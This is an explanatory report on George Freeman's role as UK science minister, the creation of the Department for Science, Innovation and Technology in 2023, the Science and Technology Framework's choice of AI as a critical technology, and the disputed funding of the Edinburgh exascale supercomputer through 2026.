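# George Freeman, the creation of the UK's science department and the 2023 Science and Technology Framework

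## How the department was created and what Freeman did

George Freeman is a British Conservative politician and former biomedical investor who has twice been the United Kingdom's science minister. He held the post in February 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and he became its first Minister of State, one rank below the cabinet minister in charge. A month later, the department published the Science and Technology Framework (the Framework), a plan to 2030 that named artificial intelligence as one of five critical technologies. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, on his first day as prime minister.

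George Freeman spent fifteen years in business before entering politics, most of them founding and financing biomedical companies around Cambridge. According to his website, he directed early-stage ventures at Merlin Biosciences, ran Amedis Pharma, and in 2003 founded 4D Biomedical, where he built research partnerships between universities, hospitals and companies. He entered the House of Commons in 2010 as MP for Mid Norfolk, began advising the government on life sciences a year later, and became the UK's first Minister for Life Sciences in 2014.

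A Secretary of State runs each British department and sits in the cabinet. Ministers of State rank next, followed by Parliamentary Under-Secretaries of State. Freeman first served as science minister at the lowest of these ranks, from 17 September 2021 to 7 July 2022, according to his official biography, *George Freeman MP*. He was at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which then held the science brief. He resigned in protest at Boris Johnson's leadership, complaining of a lack of candour with Parliament, according to Chemistry World's *George Freeman returns to government as science minister*. Sunak brought him back to BEIS as a Minister of State on 26 October 2022. Freeman kept that rank when he moved to DSIT and held it until he left the government on 13 November 2023.

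### The reorganisation of 7 February 2023

Sunak announced the change in a written statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2023). "I have today created four new Departments," he wrote, and he linked them to his promises on inflation, growth, debt, hospital waiting lists and small boats. In a press release, Downing Street said DSIT's job was to turn scientific and technical innovations into practical solutions, which it expected to lead to better public services and better-paid jobs (*PM*, 2023).

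BEIS ceased to exist. Its science and research work went to DSIT and its energy work to a new Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, while the rest merged with the Department for International Trade to form a Department for Business and Trade, as Research Professional News' *Rishi Sunak splits up business department* reported. The fourth "new" department was the existing culture department, DCMS, without its digital brief, which moved to DSIT.

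That digital brief was a large part of the new ministry. Nixon, Dickinson and Bektimirova (2023), in *Wired for Success*, a report for the centre-right think tank Onward, counted around 935 officials from BEIS and 800 from DCMS. DSIT also took in the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, and the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, a Cabinet Office unit. The strategy office still had to push science policy across all of government, but now from inside one department.

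Science and digital policy were separated after a secret recording in December 2010 caught Vince Cable, then business secretary, boasting that he had "declared war" on the media owner Rupert Murdoch. As a result, his department lost digital technology to DCMS. In *Dsit will aid science policy but poses questions for science advice*, Willetts, who was science minister from 2010 to 2014, called this divide "the most dysfunctional in the system". He said cabinet committees argued over which department owned quantum technologies or cybersecurity, and the dispute delayed a semiconductor strategy. He thought DSIT solved this, but was less happy that universities stayed with the Department for Education, which left one department responsible for their teaching and another for their research. He also wondered whether a chief scientific adviser drawn further into science policy could still give independent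 advice to the whole cabinet.

The change also raised science from a junior minister's job inside BEIS to a post with its own Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan. She had been culture secretary until that morning and universities minister before that. According to Times Higher Education's *Michelle Donelan to lead new science department in UK government* (2023), this put the science brief in a far stronger position.

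Physics World's *Science elevated to cabinet position in UK government shake-up* (2023) called the new post the first at cabinet level for science in decades. This was slightly overstated, since Gordon Brown had set up a Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills in 2007. In *Department is Conservatives' latest effort to square industrial strategy with free-market ideology*, the science policy scholar Kieron Flanagan likened DSIT to the Office of Science and Technology that John Major created in 1992, a small Cabinet Office unit represented by a cabinet minister.

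Research bodies welcomed the new department, and most of them also made requests. Many of the tributes that the government published in *Science, innovation and technology takes top seat at Cabinet table* (2023) asked Donelan to get Britain back into Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme. Daniel Rathbone of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group for research, worried that the upheaval in Whitehall would take up time and money meant for science. The largest civil service union, which was in dispute with Sunak, was blunter. Civil Service World's *Sunak breaks up BEIS and 'refocuses' DCMS* quoted the union comparing the changes to moving deckchairs on the Titanic.

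### Was Freeman a founder of the department?

Freeman had suggested something similar seven months earlier. On 12 July 2022, five days after he resigned and with the Conservatives about to choose Johnson's successor, he asked a question from the back benches to his former boss, the business secretary Kwasi Kwarteng. He asked whether the next prime minister should put science, technology and innovation at the heart of the economy, "perhaps even with a Cabinet Minister for it". Kwarteng replied that this was "absolutely essential", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2022).

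The question shows that Freeman wanted science in the cabinet before Sunak put it there, but little more. He asked for a minister, qualified the request with "perhaps", and did not mention a department.

Many others wanted a cabinet-level science minister too. In August 2022 Baroness Brown of Cambridge, chair of the House of Lords science committee, urged the next prime minister to appoint one, as reported in Times Higher Education's *UK science strategy 'unclear and lacks focus', peers warn* (2022). On the day of Donelan's appointment, Adrian Smith, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, said the society had "long called for such a cabinet level position" (Royal Society, 2023).

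The most likely outside influence was William Hague, a former Conservative leader to whom Sunak was thought to listen. That same summer, Hague called for a science secretary with the authority to "crack departmental heads together". He complained that science ministers changed too often and ranked too low, which fairly described Freeman's first spell in the job. After DSIT was created, Times Higher Education's *Scientific methods* said Hague's advice to create the post had been "heeded".

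Sunak made the decision to create the department. He told Parliament that he had created the new departments, and Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, named him as the creator of DSIT. The Institute for Government, a think tank on how Whitehall works, published that article in defence of the department when Burnham closed it. The article does not mention Freeman, and neither does Willetts in his account of why the change made sense. UKTN (2023), a trade publication, gave Freeman the most credit, writing that he "was part of the establishment" of DSIT, a phrase that could describe either an architect of the department or a minister who happened to be in post.

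Freeman's statements point to the second reading. On the day, Freeman (2023) wrote in *Minister of State* of the "huge honour and privilege" of being named the department's first Minister of State, and he put Donelan's name beside his own. Sunak had just passed him over for the cabinet, and for some hours Research Professional News was unsure what job, if any, he would have.

Times Higher Education's *Science minister George Freeman quits in UK Cabinet reshuffle* (2023) reports the proudest achievements from his resignation letter nine months later as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, and the return to Horizon Europe. The department's creation was not among them. Freeman thanked Sunak for the wider science agenda and called Sunak's commitment "transformational". On his website, Freeman says that he set two missions as science minister, to make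 Britain a "science superpower" and an "innovation nation", but about DSIT he says only that he was appointed to it.

When an interviewer from the Institute for Government suggested that the life sciences post of 2014 had been more or less made for him, Freeman traced it back to work he had done with the prime minister and the chancellor three or four years earlier. He makes no similar claim about DSIT, and none of these accounts, including his own, shows him designing it. He was an early advocate of a cabinet post for science and the first person to hold his rank in the new department, but the evidence does not support calling him its founder. He later welcomed DSIT's abolition in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026).

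### Who held the AI brief

DSIT began with the smallest ministerial team of the new departments, by the Institute for Government's count. Freeman was its most experienced minister on science, but artificial intelligence was not part of his brief. On 15 March 2023 he answered the department's first question in the Commons, on the space industry, and said it was a privilege "to open the batting", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023).

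He had come closest to it at BEIS, where his brief included intellectual property. On 28 June 2022 the government's Intellectual Property Office proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of work. AI developers wanted the exception because they train their models that way, but the creative industries strongly opposed it. On 1 February 2023, six days before DSIT was created, Freeman told the Commons that the government was dropping the plan. He added that the proposals "were published after I left government", but he resigned on 7 July, more than a week after they appeared. Managing IP's *UK IP minister moves on but questions remain over AI comments* pointed out the discrepancy. Neither Freeman nor BEIS had replied to Managing IP when the article went to press.

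A month after DSIT was created, Freeman's responsibility for intellectual property passed to Viscount Camrose, a member of the House of Lords. Camrose joined the department on 7 March 2023 as a Parliamentary Under-Secretary (Intellectual Property Office, 2023), with the title Minister for AI and Intellectual Property. The role was new and took intellectual property out of the science portfolio, according to *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023) by CITMA, the trade mark attorneys' institute.

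Even Camrose may have led on AI only in a limited sense. IAPP's *The Viscount Camrose*, a profile by an association of privacy professionals, lists first among his duties supporting the delivery of the government's AI programme "in the Lords", alongside cyber security and the mapping agency Ordnance Survey. That wording suggests he spoke in the upper house for a policy that Donelan, as Secretary of State, directed from the Commons. A tech and digital minister had another, separate brief. Donelan was about to go on maternity leave, with Chloe Smith, a Norfolk MP like Freeman, standing in for her.

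The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Science and innovation Department created* lists Horizon Europe, the life sciences and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, among Freeman's responsibilities. A fuller official list, *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Research and Innovation)*, adds space, ARIA, quantum technologies and engineering biology, though it may describe the job as his successor did it. If it also applies to Freeman's time, he was responsible for two of the five critical technologies, quantum technologies and engineering biology, but not for AI, semiconductors or telecommunications.

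Freeman had been the government's main voice on science, so working under a Secretary of State for science was in one respect a step down. Times Higher Education wrote that Donelan's arrival had "perhaps eroded" his leadership of the subject, although his formal rank never changed.

### Departure and verdicts

Freeman left by choice on 13 November 2023, during another of Sunak's reshuffles. He had told the chief whip in September that he meant to go, and his letter gave his health, his family and life beyond the front bench as the reasons. In January 2024 he gave another reason in a blog post, writing that he had been "exhausted, bust and depressed" and could not meet a sharp rise in his mortgage payments on a salary of £118,000, as Times Higher Education's *Ex-science minister says he quit over mortgage bill increase* (2024) reported.

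Most of the research world was sorry to lose Freeman. In *Farewell George Freeman, hello Andrew Griffith*, James Coe, an editor at the higher education website Wonkhe, wrote that few people had argued for research spending as loudly or for as long, and credited him with holding out for Horizon Europe when a deal looked unlikely. But Coe also thought Freeman had left behind "policy litter". For example, Freeman had talked constantly about regional clusters of research and industry, but there was little money to build them. Coe attributed this partly to other parts of the government, which were pursuing different aims.

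The Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for the spending Freeman championed, was warmer. Its policy officer Camilla d'Angelo wrote a week after he left that he had shown "unmatched dedication to the brief". In *A shuffle of the Science Minister deck*, d'Angelo (2023) expected people to remember him above all for Horizon Europe. He had handled the negotiations through a deadlock that kept Britain out for two and a half years, and had meanwhile led work on Pioneer, the scheme the government would have used if the talks had failed. She wrote that he "helped to establish" ARIA. She mentioned DSIT only as one of the developments of his time in office, alongside the boom in research funding.

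## The case for the strategy: a science superpower and five critical technologies

In August 2019, soon after becoming prime minister, Boris Johnson announced a fast-track visa for scientists and said he wanted the UK "to continue to be a global science superpower" after it left the EU, as Yeager reported in *UK Announces Fast-Track Visa to Recruit Top Scientists*. Freeman told a meeting at the Conservative conference in October 2023 that he had coined the phrase "science superpower", according to Times Higher Education's *Freeman* (2023). He may have, but he is the only source for the claim, and Johnson made his statement two years before Freeman first became science minister.

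Freeman used "science superpower" for Britain's role in the world and "innovation nation" for its domestic economy, which too often failed to turn discoveries into large companies. In March 2022 he told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that "innovation nation" came from a 1990s Labour Party paper, and that he had chosen it to show that the project was not partisan (*Delivering a UK science and technology strategy*, 2022).

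Ministers and their advisers disagreed on whether Britain was already a science superpower. Johnson wanted it to "continue" as one, while the government spoke of "cementing" its place when it launched the Framework in 2023. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in 2022 that Britain was one, and that the problem was putting the science to use. Freeman agreed about the problem but would not call Britain a superpower.

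### Freeman's argument

Freeman told the Lords that Britain could not cut, borrow or tax its way out of its deficit, so it needed industries growing at 50% or 100% a year, and that those industries were based on science. In a Cambridge lecture in April 2022, summarised in *What do we mean by a Science Superpower?* (Francis and Foster, 2022), he said that post-war reconstruction had dominated the economy until 1979, followed by finance and services until the crash of 2008. He thought science and technology should drive the next cycle.

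Freeman developed the argument in a speech to the think tank Onward on 11 January 2023. He said the previous decade had shown the need for a "more resilient, sustainable, model of economic growth", as Coe reported in *Freeman sets out his agenda*. He also argued that science would become "as key to our geopolitical security as our military capabilities", according to Times Higher Education's *UK Horizon alternative 'aims to make Brussels pick up the phone'* (2023).

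Freeman's remedies were more practical than the slogans. D'Angelo (2023), in *'Science Superpower'*, highlighted his plans to steer pension funds towards young technology companies and to use freedom from EU rules to make the UK a "test bed" for new industries. He also wanted to build up about thirty regional clusters beyond the "golden triangle" of London, Oxford and Cambridge.

Freeman returned to Onward on 2 February, five days before Sunak created DSIT. "We are not a science superpower yet," he said, in remarks that Research Professional News reported in *Nation risks becoming "small science powerhouse rather than a global science superpower"*. He listed five conditions:

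- world-class science, which he said Britain already had;
- global impact, through work on problems such as melting ice caps and polluted oceans;
- career paths that let British scientists work abroad and bring the best foreign ones in;
- more industrial R&D;
- defence of the values of good science, including free thought.

He emphasised industry most. He said that if Britain stopped focusing on "the industrial money", it would end up as a "small science powerhouse".

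The figures he had given the Lords show why. He said China invested £240 billion a year and America £180 billion, while the British budget was rising from £15 billion to £20 billion and then £22 billion. The British figures covered only public money, and he did not say what the other two covered, but whatever they included, the UK could not win by government spending. Vallance gave the same committee a better reason to seek investment from companies. About eleven countries had raised research spending as steeply as Britain hoped to, and all relied on a very large increase in private investment, about three pounds for every public one.

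In 2022 Freeman called for £100 billion of extra investment over six years to lift R&D to 2.4% of GDP, the average for rich countries. By January 2023 he thought the true figure might already be 2.8%, because official statistics had missed much of the research in small firms. This weakened one of his premises, since Britain had apparently already passed the target and its economy was still stagnant.

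The physicist Richard Jones, who spoke on Onward's panel the day after the January speech, raised a harder problem, which was that backing the industries in which a country believes itself strong does not automatically bring growth. In his reply, *Science Superpower*, he agreed with Freeman about applying science and about clusters. But he cited work by the economist Diane Coyle, who found that high-tech sectors had contributed most to Britain's productivity slowdown. In pharmaceuticals, productivity grew by 0.6% a year between 1998 and 2008 and then fell by 0.2% a year from 2009 to 2019. Freeman knew this part of the economy best, and he had suggested that life sciences might supply £10 billion to £15 billion of the new investment. Jones still supported the strategy, provided that the government spread industrial research to places such as Oldham and Manchester.

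### What the Framework contained

In August 2022 the Lords committee warned that the superpower ambition would become "just an empty slogan" unless ministers focused on delivery, according to UK Parliament's *Unfocused science and technology strategy risks "science superpower" becoming an empty slogan* (2022). The government published its formal reply on 6 March 2023, the same day as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2023).

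The Framework has ten strands. One is about choosing which technologies to favour, and the other nine are tools for helping them. Each strand had a lead department, which was to have an action plan ready by summer 2023.

| Strand | Lead department | One early commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical technologies | DSIT | A white paper on AI regulation |
| Signalling UK strengths | DSIT | A campaign for investors on the US West Coast |
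| Investment in R&D | DSIT | Pilot "innovation accelerators" in city regions |
| Talent and skills | Department for Education | A dashboard of supply and demand for technology skills |
| Finance for companies | Treasury | Talks with pension schemes |
| Procurement | Cabinet Office | A minimum share of government purchasing for innovation in critical technologies |
| International opportunities | Foreign Office | A £119 million fund for research partnerships |
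| Physical and digital infrastructure | DSIT | A review of the UK's compute needs |
| Regulation and standards | DSIT | Action on Vallance's review of technology regulation |
| Innovative public sector | DSIT | Science and engineering graduates to fill half of the civil service's fast-track scheme |

Stuart Wainwright, director of the Government Office for Science, made the best argument for this design a year before the Framework appeared. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that to excel at quantum technologies, Britain would need research money and might also need new regulation, security measures, foreign investment and infrastructure. Different departments controlled these, and until recently nobody had been able to make them act together.

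Other departments led four of the strands, so DSIT could not deliver the plan alone. The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet committee that Johnson had created in 2021, was responsible for overseeing them. It met monthly, with the prime minister as chair and Donelan as deputy chair. In her *2023 Statement on the Science and Technology Framework*, Donelan (2023) told the Commons that the council would hold departments to account. DSIT also promised to publish a progress report by the end of 2023.

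Some of the goals for 2030 had numerical targets. The government wanted at least 80% of the public to believe that science could create more work opportunities, up from 57%, and it repeated an older pledge to raise public R&D spending outside the Greater South East by at least 40%. Freeman had called business investment in R&D the difference between a powerhouse and a superpower, but the government did not say how large an increase it wanted, so the Framework gave no way to judge whether investment had risen enough.

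The ten-part structure survived a change of government. Labour replaced the document in April 2025 but kept ten "levers" on almost identical subjects (UK Government, 2025). The main change was to the first strand, where "identifying" critical technologies became "developing and deploying" them.

### Why artificial intelligence was on the list

Officials assessed more than fifty technologies against eight criteria. Four were policy areas: the environment, health and life sciences, the digital economy, and national security and defence. The other four concerned the technology itself: how Britain compared internationally, how far other work depended on it (the "foundational" criterion), its market potential, and "threats and resilience". They selected five technologies: AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies.

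The Framework contains no scores or weights and does not name the rejected technologies, so nobody could use it to repeat the approach, which DSIT called "robust and repeatable". Readers also cannot tell whether AI was selected by a wide or narrow margin, or on which criteria.

The Framework also gives little information about British strength in AI. It credits the UK with "global leadership" in AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology, and offers general evidence about the country, such as a technology sector worth more than a trillion dollars and four of the world's top ten universities. It includes no figures comparing British AI research or companies with those elsewhere. Vallance had complained to the Lords about this habit of calling Britain world class without defining the term or giving comparative data, and had set up a unit in the Government Office for Science to supply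 "unvarnished" comparisons.

Vallance made a more careful case for the choice. He told the Lords that Britain had "a lot of strength" in particular areas of AI, but perhaps needed to work on infrastructure, skills and the use of AI in public services. A government could help to fill those gaps. Donelan (2023) added in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that AI was a general purpose technology, already useful in fields from medicine to climate change. Such a technology would plausibly do well on several of the eight criteria.

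For each technology it called "critical", the government committed to a cross-government action plan and a plan to protect Britain's advantage from hostile states. Ministers also said they must be prepared "to intervene to shape markets" where necessary, and would consider where the country needed secure supply chains. They would weigh whether to "own" each technology, collaborate on it with other countries or only secure access to it. Vallance had told the Lords that a country that chooses only to access a technology should stop investing in it, or it will spread its money too thinly. The council would review the list every year, with "a high bar to major change".

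For AI, the government promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, which Donelan set out in a white paper on 29 March. It also promised to recruit promising researchers from abroad, develop AI standards and use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in public services. None of these plans specified what British AI should achieve by 2030.

The Framework says very little about the risks of AI. Two passages refer to using large language models in the public sector "while managing the risks", without naming any. The promised protection against hostile states concerned threats to Britain's lead in AI, not harm that AI might cause. On engineering biology, by contrast, the government said it would develop a strategic approach to "mitigate the risks" of its applications across the economy. The Framework does not discuss accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of human control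 over AI. However, the white paper was three weeks away and was the natural place for such questions, and the regulation strand did include "safeguarding citizens" among its aims.

### The opening package

Sunak and Donelan launched the Framework with "over £370 million" of new funding, as part of a wider set of projects worth about £500 million. The items in the UK Government's press release, *Plan to forge a better Britain through science and technology unveiled*, add up as follows.

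| Item | Amount | New money, by the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Technology missions in AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology | £250 million | Yes |
| Joint investment with companies and philanthropists | Up to £50 million | Yes, subject to business cases |
| Better laboratories in universities and institutes | £50 million | Yes |
| Increase for a seed fund for young science companies | £10 million | Yes |
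| Quantum computing centre for the company PsiQuantum | £9 million | Yes |
| Search for future AI research leaders | £8 million | Yes |
| PhDs in AI | £117 million | No |

The new items total £377 million, or £494 million with the PhD money. Without the joint investment, which still needed approval, the new money was £327 million. The package was small compared with the existing public R&D budget, which the government planned to raise to £20 billion a year.

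The package's largest commitment to AI alone was £117 million for PhDs, which the government had announced before. Donelan called it "an additional £117 million", on top of earlier commitments, in her written statement of 6 March, *Science and Technology Update*, but that day's press release and her speech to the Commons on 7 March listed it as existing funding. The only new sum for AI alone was £8 million to find research leaders. The press release did not specify AI's share of the £250 million or the cost of the planned supercomputers. Semiconductors and telecommunications got no dedicated funding, although the government promised further announcements on both.

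### Who wrote it

Donelan signed the Framework's foreword, but much of the thinking behind it predated her arrival. The Office for Science and Technology Strategy, then in the Cabinet Office, had been working on it under Johnson. Its director-general, Andrew McCosh, told the Lords in March 2022 that his team was developing criteria for choosing between technologies and that he expected to have a clear set of ten-year aims by the end of that year. His deputy director, Louise Dunsby, said the office would identify critical technologies and then work out how government should use its "levers" to support them. The Framework is organised in the same way. The Government Office for Science supplied the technology assessments.

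Vallance's influence is easiest to trace. Civil Service's *UK's quest to be a global science superpower* (2022) contains his account of helping Johnson set up both the strategy office and the council. When he appeared before the Lords a week after McCosh, he discussed the office's four priority areas, which became four of the eight criteria. Asked how to get from such broad areas to something specific to Britain, he gave engineering biology, AI and quantum as examples, the three technologies that shared the £250 million a year later. Officials were therefore already considering half the criteria and three of the five chosen technologies before Sunak became prime minister.

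Freeman had a seat on the council during his first spell as science minister. He told the Lords that he and Vallance had "set out the mission" at its first meeting, and that he and Kwarteng had agreed to bring it a paper on quantum technologies. But he was out of government from July to October 2022, much of the period in which McCosh's team was due to settle its aims. Many of the Framework's tools, such as pension money, procurement and looser regulation, match what he had called for. McCosh and Vallance had called for similar things, so the overlap does not show whose ideas they were.

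The Framework does not mention Freeman or use the phrase "innovation nation". The government's press release quoted Sunak, Donelan and the biologist Paul Nurse, who had just reviewed Britain's research organisations. The National Quantum Computing Centre, a public body, credited the announcement to the prime minister and the "Minister of State" in *The government announces the plan to forge a better Britain*, but the second title looks like a slip for Secretary of State. Freeman's documented role came afterwards, when he answered for the plan in Parliament, for example in a written reply on research spending in May (Freeman (2023), in *Research*). The published documents do not show who added semiconductors and telecommunications, whether ministers altered the officials' list, or whether Freeman argued for AI.

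### Regulating AI by its uses

Freeman defended the government's approach to AI, although it was outside his brief. Church interviewed him in 2023 for The House, a magazine about Parliament (*The George Freeman interview*). Freeman said the EU had decided to regulate "one thing called AI", whereas Britain saw "a suite of technologies, with hugely different applications" and wanted to regulate the application. This simplified the EU's position, since its draft AI Act also based many of its rules on how people would use a system. Freeman's reason for regulating applications was that "demonising a technology" had usually proved a mistake, and that rules should address everyday concerns about where and how AI was working.

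There are good reasons for this. A system that misreads medical scans does a different kind of harm from one that recommends the wrong films, and a health regulator is better placed to judge errors in reading scans. But some effects of AI are not limited to one application. Church quoted Giulia Gentile, a researcher on AI regulation at the London School of Economics, who said after the March white paper that the government seemed to be "allowing innovation to triumph as a value in itself". Gentile complained that it had not considered the wider disruption to society.

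Jobs are one example. Church cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could replace the equivalent of 300 million full-time posts, and asked Freeman about it. Freeman was not worried, saying that new technologies had always created at least as many jobs as they replaced, and that people in repetitive, stressful work could move to something better if the government had ways to train them. His answer depends on AI affecting jobs as earlier technologies did, and on retraining that regulators of individual applications have no power to provide.

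## The promises on computing power and what became of them

The Framework promised a review of Britain's computing needs, and the government published the *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* on the same day, 6 March 2023. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led the review's five-person panel.

The panel found that Britain had fallen far behind. In 2005 Britain and Japan had about the same computing power, and only the United States had more. By November 2022 Britain ranked tenth, with 1.3% of the world's capacity. Its most powerful public machine, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, ranked 28th on the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. Frontier, the American machine at the top of the list, was 56 times as powerful.

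During the pandemic, ARCHER2's predecessor could model only parts of the virus, which slowed work in support of vaccines. Japan's Fugaku, about a hundred times as powerful, simulated how droplets spread the virus from person to person, and the results influenced many governments' policies on masks. Britain also had no public machine dedicated to AI, while Canada funded hundreds of advanced chips for each of its three national AI institutes.

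The panel made ten recommendations. Ghahramani stressed three in his covering letter: a national body to plan and coordinate compute, an exascale machine built in phases, and an immediate increase in capacity for AI research. Under the timetable, the AI Research Resource would start in summer 2023 and the full exascale machine would be running in 2026.

### The £900 million pledge

Information Age's *Government mulls building £800m supercomputer* cited a Bloomberg story that DSIT had asked the Treasury for £800 million for an exascale machine. Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* reported that the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, said in the Budget of 15 March 2023 that he was committing around £900 million to carry out the review's recommendations "because AI needs computing horsepower".

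The Budget document added a condition, making the investment "subject to the usual business case processes", as quoted in *UK Exascale comes a big step closer*, an article by EPCC, Edinburgh University's supercomputing centre. The next day's press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* (2023), omitted the condition and rounded the sum up to "around £1 billion" in its opening summary. Donelan said in the release that the government was "putting our money where our mouth is".

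Freeman's only documented part in this was a written answer. On Budget day, an MP asked which department's budget would supply the £900 million, and when. Freeman replied a week later, without naming a budget, that the government would invest the money "subject to business case approval", starting that year, and would give details once it had finished the business cases (Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023)). Hunt had made the pledge, and Donelan made the later announcement about Edinburgh. Other Conservatives argued the party's case in the 2024 and 2025 Commons exchanges over the money, described below.

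### Why "AI exaflops" do not make a machine exascale

Hunt had justified the whole sum by citing AI's need for computing power, although part of it was for a machine with much wider uses. Coveney, in *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, complained that it was unclear whether the government planned a separate AI project or meant that an exascale machine would also be good for AI. UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* later showed that the government had planned two projects.

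Engineers measure the speed of both kinds of machine in flops, or floating point operations per second. An operation is a piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, but the amount of computing it takes depends on how precisely the computer stores them. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant digits. Models of the climate or of a fusion reactor often need that precision because each of their many steps starts from the result of the last, so small rounding errors can build up. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers, so AI chips often use 16 bits or even 8. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, so the same chip can process many more of them each second.

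A machine therefore has at least two speeds. The review's text credits Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, with 10 exaflops of "AI performance", while its table of the world's most powerful systems lists Leonardo at 175 petaflops, or 0.175 exaflops. The first figure is about 57 times the second.

Isambard-AI is the Bristol machine that became the largest part of the AI Research Resource. Its designers rated it at about 21 exaflops at 8-bit precision and about 0.25 exaflops at 64-bit. The threshold for exascale is one exaflop at 64-bit precision, so Isambard-AI reaches about a quarter of it.

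### Edinburgh chosen, then shelved

In October 2023 Donelan announced that Edinburgh was the preferred site for the first phase of the exascale service. The new machine would be fifty times as powerful as ARCHER2, according to Sifted's *Edinburgh to host next generation supercomputer in AI safety push*. ARCHER2 ran at 20 petaflops, so the new machine would run at about one exaflop. Edinburgh had been preparing for years. *National Supercomputing* (Parsons, 2025), a set of slides by EPCC's director, dates the first draft of a business case to August 2019.

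The sums changed several times over the next two years.

| Date | Exascale or national machine in Edinburgh | AI Research Resource |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Share of a joint pledge of about £900 million | Share of the same pledge |
| November 2023 | No new sum | £300 million confirmed for machines in Bristol and Cambridge |
| August 2024 | £800 million shelved | Further £500 million shelved, £300 million kept |
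| June and July 2025 | Up to £750 million promised | £1 billion promised for expansion |

By the time Labour won the July 2024 election, the Conservatives' promises came to £1.6 billion, well above the original £900 million. The new government shelved £1.3 billion at the start of August. It kept the remaining £300 million because that money was already in place, according to The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding*. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that Edinburgh University had by then spent £31 million on a building for the exascale machine. The trade body techUK, whose director of technology had sat on the review panel, said ministers needed to make new proposals quickly.

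### Was the money ever there?

Labour said the Conservatives had announced the projects without funding them. Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, wrote in September 2024 that the exascale project had appeared in the 2023 Budget "but no new funding was allocated for it" (Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024)). Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that nobody had been able to show him "a single piece of paper" from DSIT confirming the funding (*Corrected oral evidence* (2024)). He said he could cut £800 million from the rest of his budget, look for new money that was not there, or carry on with "smoke and mirrors". He denied cutting the programme, saying it "did not exist in the first place".

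Andrew Griffith, who had succeeded Freeman as science minister and now shadowed Kyle, disagreed. He told the BBC that officials had expected DSIT to underspend its budget that year. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Dawn Butler and Andrew Griffith* (2024), he said the money for the exascale machine was to come through UKRI, which received nearly £9 billion a year, and that Kyle's predecessor had written to UKRI's chief executive to say the machine was a priority. His colleague Alan Mak later told the Commons that the project had been "fully funded". Kyle replied that the Treasury had sent his department no letter committing the money, according to Parallel Parliament.

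Much of this dispute was about what "funded" means. Kyle was looking for money that the Treasury had set aside for the project. Griffith was describing a project that UKRI would pay for out of its general budget, which the Conservatives meant to increase if they won the election. He even called it "a project that the Treasury never loved". An underspend in one year would have made little difference, since the machine would take several years to build.

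The documents mostly support Labour. Both the Budget and Freeman's answer made the money conditional on business cases. In March 2024 Griffith himself was asked how much of the £900 million the government had allocated. He replied that it had "committed" the full sum, but the allocation he cited was the £300 million for the AI Research Resource (Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024)). If that came out of the £900 million, only £600 million was left for a machine priced at £800 million.

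Griffith's claim that the money was in UKRI's budget is even harder to reconcile with UKRI's own position. In an undated statement on large-scale compute, UKRI wrote that it had taken no decision and that projects would go ahead only "once funding has been identified". It probably wrote this before September 2024, when it added a note that the exascale project was "paused, not cancelled".

The letter to UKRI would be the best evidence for the Conservatives. Griffith did not quote it in the debate, and Kyle's remark two months later suggests that he had not seen it. The letter could show that ministers had told UKRI to put the machine ahead of other research, which would make the plan more serious than Kyle allowed, but it would not show that the Treasury had provided £800 million. "Fully funded" was therefore too strong. Kyle's claim that there had been no programme was also too strong, because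 the government had chosen a site and the university had put up a building.

### The revival and the machines in late 2026

Labour revived the project ten months after shelving it. Times Higher Education reported that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had included up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh in her June 2025 spending review. Vallance, by then Labour's science minister, said in July that it would replace ARCHER2. A separate £1 billion would help increase the country's AI compute twentyfold by 2030. He added that exascale computing "is not necessarily for AI and has many other uses" (Parallel Parliament's *University of Edinburgh* (2025)), a distinction that Hunt's Budget speech had blurred.

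The Edinburgh machine does not exist yet. Builders had completed the steel frame of its hall by 22 September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). The search for a supplier began only at the end of July 2026. EPCC (2026) expects to name the winner early in 2027 and open the service in the first quarter of 2028, about two years later than the review wanted. The hall will supply the machine with 24 megawatts, about fourteen times what Edinburgh Airport uses.

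It is also uncertain whether the machine will be exascale. EPCC describes it only as a large system built around graphics processors, similar to those the EU is installing, and says the full details will depend on the procurement. UKRI decided to close ARCHER2 in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called this inexplicable, but said the delay had at least given researchers time to adapt much of their software to the new kind of hardware.

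In June 2026 the government announced £750 million for a national AI supercomputer as part of an AI Hardware Plan (Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026)). Awani described the money as new, but the sum is the same as for the Edinburgh supercomputer, and it is not clear whether the government meant a second machine.

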